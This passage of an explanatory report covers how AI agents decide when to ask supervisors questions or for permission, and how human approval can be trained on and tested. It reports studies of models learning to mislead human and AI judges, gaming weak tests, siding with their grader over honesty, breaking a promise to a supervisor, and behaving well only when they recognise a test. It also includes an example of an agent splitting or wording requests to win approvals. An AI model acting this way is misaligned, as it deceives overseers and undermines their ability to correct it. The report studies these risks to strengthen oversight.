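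### Putting a price on interruptions

Other training methods charge for interruptions more directly and reward an agent for staying silent when it should. *PACT* (2026), which trains robots that work alongside people, gives these rewards, where c is the price of a question:

| | Question was needed | Question was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

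If the robot estimates a probability p that a question is needed, it earns p − c on average by asking and 1 − 2p by staying silent. It should therefore ask when p is above (1 + c)/3, which is 40% when c is 0.2. Even if c were zero, the robot should stay silent when p is below a third, because correct silence earns a reward.

A fixed penalty for asking questions can't suit both a manager at a desk and one giving a presentation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that receives the size of the penalty along with each request. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, minus the penalty for each question and a smaller or larger deduction depending on the answer's length in words. If someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the model can ask whether they mean the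 men's or women's team, answer for both, or guess. It should ask only if the reply is likely to improve accuracy by more than the penalty.

The model that Berant and colleagues trained adjusted its behavior to the penalty for asking, including penalties it had not seen in training. Models that only had the penalties explained in their instructions mostly failed to adjust, even when they reasoned step by step. An agent trained this way could be given a higher penalty for asking while the manager's calendar shows a meeting. But Berant and colleagues tested short questions and answers, not hours of work, and their users were simulated.

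Agents tend to ask more questions than is worthwhile when there is no penalty for asking. In an experiment with web agents that learn users' preferences, *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) found that agents asked 1.79 times as many questions when the penalty was removed, and the net benefit fell.

Training can also reward a question according to how much the user's reply helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's chance of reaching the right answer with and without the reply. Even an on-topic question gets no reward if the reply doesn't change that chance. This reward provides no training signal when the model never asks, so the method adds a separate one for recognising which requests are ambiguous.

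A developer who can't retrain a model can cap the number of questions it asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested caps of one, two and three questions on eight models doing customer-service tasks. They measured the burden on users by giving more weight to questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. The caps cut this burden by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of their original task scores.

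The second range overstates how well caps work, because the models scored fairly well without asking anything. The caps kept only 49–80% of the improvement from asking. Instructions to ask sparingly cut the burden by just 16%.

Some models used their questions much better than others. On one set of tasks with no cap on questions, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A strict cap therefore holds back a good questioner more than a poor one. Checking each question against a record of what the user has already said also helps avoid pointless questions, and it cut the burden by a further 13% with little loss in task scores.

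### Whether models judge their own chances well

A penalty for asking questions doesn't help an agent that misjudges its chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose threshold formula appeared earlier, tested how eight models judge this chance. The main tests used records of real decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. A model first predicted, for example, whether a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it to a person.

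The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule had been in similar cases, to separate caution from self-confidence. They estimated each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would probably escalate more than half of their decisions even if the rule were always right.

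By the cost formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an interruption. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91% and behaved as if a mistake were 11 times as bad. Nobody had told either model how bad a mistake would be. A company that switches models could therefore unintentionally change how often its staff are interrupted.

The researchers then left out the information about accuracy and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

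Stating how bad a wrong answer was compared with escalating helped, especially when the model also reasoned at length. In the next test, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so the best policy was to escalate when accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often the models made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
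| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Costs alone barely helped Qwen. They may have helped GPT-5-mini because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

Training on worked examples was more effective. The examples showed Qwen how to find the stated accuracy and apply the cost formula to it. It then made the right choice in 98–100% of cases, including those about films, which it had not trained on.

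When the researchers left out the stated accuracy, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This guess is harmless when a mistake is 50 times as bad as escalating, because the model should then escalate almost everything. When a mistake was four times as bad, the model was right only 48–68% of the time, little better than chance.

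The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule rather than to judge its own accuracy. An agent working on a shared drive isn't told how often it is right about old contracts. A developer could provide that figure by recording how often the agent's past decisions of each kind were correct, but someone would have to check them.

### Asking for facts and asking for permission

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks for facts it lacks. But an agent can have every relevant fact and still need permission, for example before deleting the 60 contracts that have no copy. A model trained only to notice missing facts might not learn to stop and ask for permission.

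*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests these two kinds of question separately. In each of its 156 short scenarios, a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent would move a picture to the trash in one scenario, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and delete it permanently in the other.

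The ten models Pochampally tested were less willing to take an action that the user hadn't requested or couldn't undo. But their stated judgement was a poor guide to their behavior. Pochampally first showed the models a proposed action and asked what they would do, then gave them the same situations as tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often during the tasks than it had said it would. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of tasks.

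The experiment can't show why, because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. Developers should still be wary of tests that only ask a model whether it would check with the user.

Written rules were more dependable, and three of the models chose correctly 97–100% of the time when the right choice followed from an explicit policy. The cases were simple and artificial, but the results support giving an agent a rule such as "ask before permanently deleting anything" instead of relying on its judgement.

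Agents also need to separate requests for permission from requests for information so that people can answer them. When a model asked only for permission and was told "Yes, go ahead with that action", it acted in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%). When it asked for permission and information together, it acted only 75% of the time, because "yes" didn't supply the missing information.

### A supervisor who is always available and right

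HiL-Bench's simulated human answers immediately, never tires and always has the correct answer to a relevant question. An agent trained with it has no reason to save a question for a better moment or to doubt the reply. If a distracted manager answered each question correctly 90% of the time, an agent that asked the right question about each of four gaps would get four correct answers only 66% of the time.

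A small change in the simulated user can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with a cap of one question and found that checking questions against a record of earlier answers raised task scores by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered them by 2.5 points when users followed the tasks' original instructions. The researchers say they don't know which kind of user is more realistic.

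*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a supervisor who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time for several agents. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the supervisor, answering a question and delaying a task. While an agent waits, it can do other work or search for the answer itself, and it can withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

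In this model, an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the supervisor can answer while the agent carries on. The best order to answer questions also depends on everything in the queue, so no agent can work out its priority alone. On average, a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had 18–31% lower costs than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it can't show when an agent should stop relying on a tired supervisor.

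## Training and testing for the supervisor's decision

Supervisors approve or refuse agents' requests all day, so their answers provide training data with little extra work. But if a developer rewards an agent for each approval, the agent could earn more reward by making its requests easy to accept, because people approve bad requests too.

### Why approval is a poor reward

Suppose an agent earns one point per approval. If the supervisor approves a share L of harmless requests and catches a share d of bad ones, a harmless request earns L points on average and a bad one earns 1 − d. The agent therefore gains only L + d − 1 points by making a harmless request instead of a bad one. If the supervisor approves every harmless request, the gain is d, or about 0.14 points at the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers. Training may then favor the bad action if it is a little easier to carry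 out.

The folder "contracts_old", with 1,340 spare copies and 60 contracts that exist nowhere else, shows how much the choice of reward matters. These two reward functions are illustrations with invented numbers:

- *Approval reward:* one point for each approved request.
- *Outcome reward:* G − 0.1T − 20H, where G is the share of spare copies removed, T is the minutes of the manager's attention used, and H is 1 if the agent deletes a contract that has no copy and 0 if it doesn't.

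| What the agent asks | Chance of approval | Manager's time | Approval reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove duplicates from contracts_old?" (deletes all 1,400 files) | 95% | 5 seconds | 0.95 | −18.1 |
| One request to delete the 1,340 copies and keep the other 60 files | 90% | 30 seconds | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The same deletion, split into 20 requests of 67 copies | 90% each | 10 minutes | 18.0 | −0.1 |

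The approval reward scores the 20 requests far higher than the single clear one, and it also scores the misleading request higher than the clear one. The outcome reward scores the clear request highest. The misleading request removes 95% of the copies on average, but its expected harm is 0.95 × 20, or 19 points.

The outcome reward requires someone to know what the right outcome was, which is easier on prepared training tasks than in real work. It would also give a full point to an agent that deleted the 1,340 copies without asking, which is more than the agent could earn by asking. That is fine if the manager has already authorised the deletion. If not, the reward needs a separate penalty for acting without permission, which applies even when the action turns out well.

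A developer who has only approvals to train on can try to correct for the supervisor's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for an automated evaluator. It points out that wrong approvals are especially harmful because they reward failed attempts, while wrong refusals mainly slow learning. A simple correction counts an approval as r = 1 and a refusal as r = 0, then replaces r with

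(r − (1 − d)) / (L + d − 1)

Bad actions then earn 0 on average and good ones earn 1. If the supervisor catches 13.6% of bad requests and approves every harmless one, an approval is worth 1 and a refusal about −6.4. The agent would have to learn mostly from rare refusals, so training would be slow and noisy. The correction also assumes d stays the same, but an agent that learns to write more persuasive requests will lower it.

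### Evidence that models learn to persuade

The best-known experiment on this risk used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on people's ratings, usually as predicted by a second model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked 45 people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

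After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The story models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model's reward depended on passing two simple tests, because the human judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but were partly wrong and harder to read.

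*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that flaws in the set-up may explain much of this. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The training software also cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

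The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers said they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training where the judge has the necessary facts. But a manager who approves a deletion without opening the folder is much like a judge who hasn't read the story. An agent trained on that manager's approvals would learn mostly from how a request sounds.

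Adding more judges doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to get wrong answers accepted. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a model against three AI judges without access to the correct answers. The share of the model's wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its accuracy stayed the same. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

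Changing the procedure worked much better. When a judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a small check. This resembles the forcing design in which people answer before they see an AI's suggestion. This procedure helps only if the judge can work out the answer, and a busy manager may not have time to.

Stricter judges can make models withhold answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), tightening an AI judge's standard cut one model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%. But across the models and judges tested, the strict standard also led models to withhold 20 to 44 such answers for every 100 new questions. An agent trained by a supervisor who refuses anything unfamiliar might likewise stop proposing useful work.

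### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for a high grade behaves the same as one that aims to do the task properly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models side with an automated grader or with another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, by changing what the models believed each preferred. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and the other party preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy did what its documents said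 the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
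|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in honesty between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. The late version was more honest than the early one when it thought honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it thought otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports. In tests of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew on average, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

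These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader was also an automated program, not a human supervisor. But a model that has learned to look for whoever scores its work could treat a supervisor's approval like a grader's score, especially if approvals feed back into its training. It could also behave well in a test of its requests only because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues saw models do this, which is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of describing the grader in a prompt.

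*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this sensitivity. During training, the model sees a label describing how strict its evaluator is, and in use, the label describes a strict one. This cut the rate at which the model agreed with false claims from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. Even when the method works, the model may behave well because it predicts a strict evaluator, so developers would need to check what it does when the label is missing or when it treats the label as false.

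### Testing the agent and supervisor together

Tests of the agent alone can't show how many harmful actions a real supervisor would stop, and tests of approval screens usually fix in advance what the agent asks. A full test would let the agent choose its requests while people do other work. It could run like this:

1. *Give people a job of their own.* Participants might write a report and attend calls while the agent sorts a shared drive. Their pay should depend on both tasks, so that neither is an obvious distraction from the other.
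2. *Let the agent interrupt them.* Requests should arrive through ordinary notifications, and participants should be able to postpone them or turn off prompts, as they can at work.
3. *Plant bad requests.* These seeded tests should cover several kinds of harm. Their share should vary between groups, for example from half of all requests to one in a hundred.
4. *Run the test for days.* A 20-minute session is too short to show what people do once prompts become routine.
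5. *Include comparison groups.* Some agents should work with no reviewer and some with only an automated one, to show what the person adds.
6. *Inspect the result.* The researchers should compare the final state of the drive with the instructions, because an agent may do harm without asking.

| Measure | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate, for each kind of request | A supervisor who catches every bad deletion could miss every data leak |
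| Legitimate approval rate | A screen that makes people refuse everything would look safe |
| Harmful actions the agent never asked about | An agent that seldom asks would look well supervised |
| Time spent, and quality of the person's own work | Interruptions would seem to have no cost |
| Comprehension, from questions about what an action would do | Lucky guesses would count as understanding |
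| Confidence in each decision | People who were wrong but certain would look the same as people who had doubts |

Researchers can score confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people say they are and whether they turn out to be right. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the experiment with four approval screens, reported a score of 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the consequence screen. People with the conventional prompt were only slightly better at judging whether their own decisions were right than someone who always said 50%.

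A single accuracy figure can't replace the two approval rates, because accuracy depends on how many of the requests are bad. In that experiment, where half the requests were bad, people decided correctly 68.3% of the time with the conventional prompt and 80.8% with the consequence screen. If people approved the same shares of bad and harmless requests when only 3% were bad, accuracy would be about 90% with the conventional prompt and 86% with the consequence screen, while approving everything would be 97% accurate. The conventional prompt would be more accurate whenever fewer than about 16% of requests were bad, because the consequence screen also made people refuse more harmless requests.

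Response times are also misleading on their own. People took longest with the chronological log, but they decided at least as well with the consequence screen. A long response time may mean that someone is reading or that they were interrupted. Click logs have the same problem. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something that hadn't worked.

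Realistic tests take a lot of time, which helps explain why they are rare. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of bad requests that supervisors catch. Even if all decisions are independent, this takes about 390 bad requests for each screen. At 50 requests a day, testing one screen takes one person 16 days if half the requests are bad, but 780 days if one in a hundred is. A company could compare many designs using a high share of bad requests and run the longer test only on the best one or two.

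### Why one study found 45% and another 13.6%

People who saw conventional prompts caught 45% of bad requests in the experiment with four approval screens, but 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differed in many ways besides how common bad requests were, so prevalence may not be the reason for the difference.

| | Four approval screens, conventional prompt | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
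| Bad requests caught | 45% | 13.6% |
| Number of bad requests | Six out of 12 | One per session |
| What people were doing | Reviewing requests | Working on coding tasks |
| Participants | 20 unpaid volunteers | 1,053 paid testers |
| Why the request was bad | It broke a rule the user had set | The command was clearly dangerous |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.3% | Not reported |

The volunteers' only task was to judge requests, and they soon had reason to expect bad ones, whereas the testers were busy with something else and had seen mostly harmless prompts. But the testers' job should have been easier in one respect, because Anthropic's command was clearly dangerous, while many of the volunteers' bad requests looked ordinary. These two figures don't show how much each difference mattered.

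How common bad requests are could still have a large effect on how many of them people refuse, even if it doesn't affect people's ability to tell bad requests from harmless ones. For example, a person who refuses 45% of bad requests and 8.3% of harmless ones could become more reluctant to refuse as bad requests became rarer. If they came to refuse only 13.6% of bad requests, with the same ability to tell the two apart, they would refuse about 0.9% of harmless ones under the standard model from signal detection theory.

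Anthropic could check this explanation by publishing what percentage of harmless commands its testers refused. If they refused far more than 0.9%, they were also worse at telling harmless commands from harmful ones, perhaps because they weren't reading the commands or didn't understand them. A better test would show randomly chosen groups the same requests and change only the share that are bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also recommends varying this share.

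### Simulated supervisors

Because tests with people take so long, researchers often use a language model to play the person. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 tasks in areas such as airline bookings, coding and bargaining. GPT-4.1 played the human, who could answer questions, comment on the agent's work, and approve or block its actions.

On average, agents completed 8.4 percentage points more tasks with the simulated human than alone. When the human also volunteered information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1 solved 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously solved. An automated check attributed seven of those 13 failures to help that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input.

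The benchmark's *Safety Rate* is the share of safety-critical tasks in which the agent took no protected action without approval. The rate was 100% when the simulated human could only approve or block actions, and 51% when it could only answer questions. Testing whether the agent asks before acting is useful, but the rate doesn't measure whether the approvals were right. If the agent always asked, the rate would be 100% even with a supervisor who approved every request.

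HAS-Bench varies the human's personality. Its coding tasks include a novice who gives sparse answers, a detailed senior reviewer and a very impatient programmer. Changing the personality moved GPT-4.1's success rate by 22 points on coding and 63 on bargaining. An agent tuned to one cooperative user may therefore do badly with others. But a fixed trait like impatience differs from fatigue, which builds up as requests arrive.

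The choice of model to play the human also matters. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 15% of 60 tasks alone and on 26.7% to 40.0% with a simulated human, depending on which of four models played the human. Wu and colleagues had four people check whether a sample of 79 scenarios was realistic and workable, and 91% passed. They didn't test whether the simulated human behaved like a real one.

A simulated supervisor for testing approvals would need to catch bad requests at a rate that changes with the number of recent requests, the share that were bad, the kind of harm, the evidence on the screen and the supervisor's other work. Telling a language model to act tired may not achieve this, because it could write short, irritable replies and still notice every wrong filename.

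Researchers could check a simulator against completed experiments. In Anthropic's set-up, the simulator's detection rate should fall over a session as the testers' did. With the four approval screens, it should reproduce people's mistakes, both the bad requests they missed and the harmless ones they refused. It should also predict the results of a new experiment before people take part, because a developer can adjust a simulator until it matches known results.

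No published study appears to have trained a tool-using agent with a supervisor whose attention runs out, but some cover parts of the problem. Zhang and colleagues define an agent's usefulness as its task reward minus a penalty for using the user's attention, and use this to study how many questions an agent should be allowed. Berant and colleagues' model learned to respond to a penalty for each question, but its simulated users didn't tire. The image-classification system described earlier did learn from simulated experts who tired, but it only chose who should classify each image.

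Such training could use a reward like the outcome reward above, with a simulated supervisor who misses more as requests pile up. The agent might learn to combine questions, put the important fact first and interrupt only for serious decisions. It might also learn to exploit the simulated supervisor's weaknesses, as models have done with AI judges, so developers would have to keep testing new versions of the agent with people.

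### Over-reliance in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The rule covers uses such as screening job applicants, but would not normally apply to an agent that tidies a shared drive.

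Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

A company could show awareness of automation bias with training records and written warnings, but these are weak evidence that people oversee a system effectively. In the survey of 203 developers, those who knew about incidents involving agents were no more careful with approvals. The company would have better evidence if it tested its own reviewers with planted errors, at a realistic error rate and workload, and reported both approval rates for each kind of error. It could also show that reviewers have enough time for each case, and that an override or a stop takes effect before the harm occurs.

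Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. A company whose reviewers catch 60% of the errors planted to test them would have to explain why that is enough for the decisions at stake, and what other safeguards deal with the remaining 40%.
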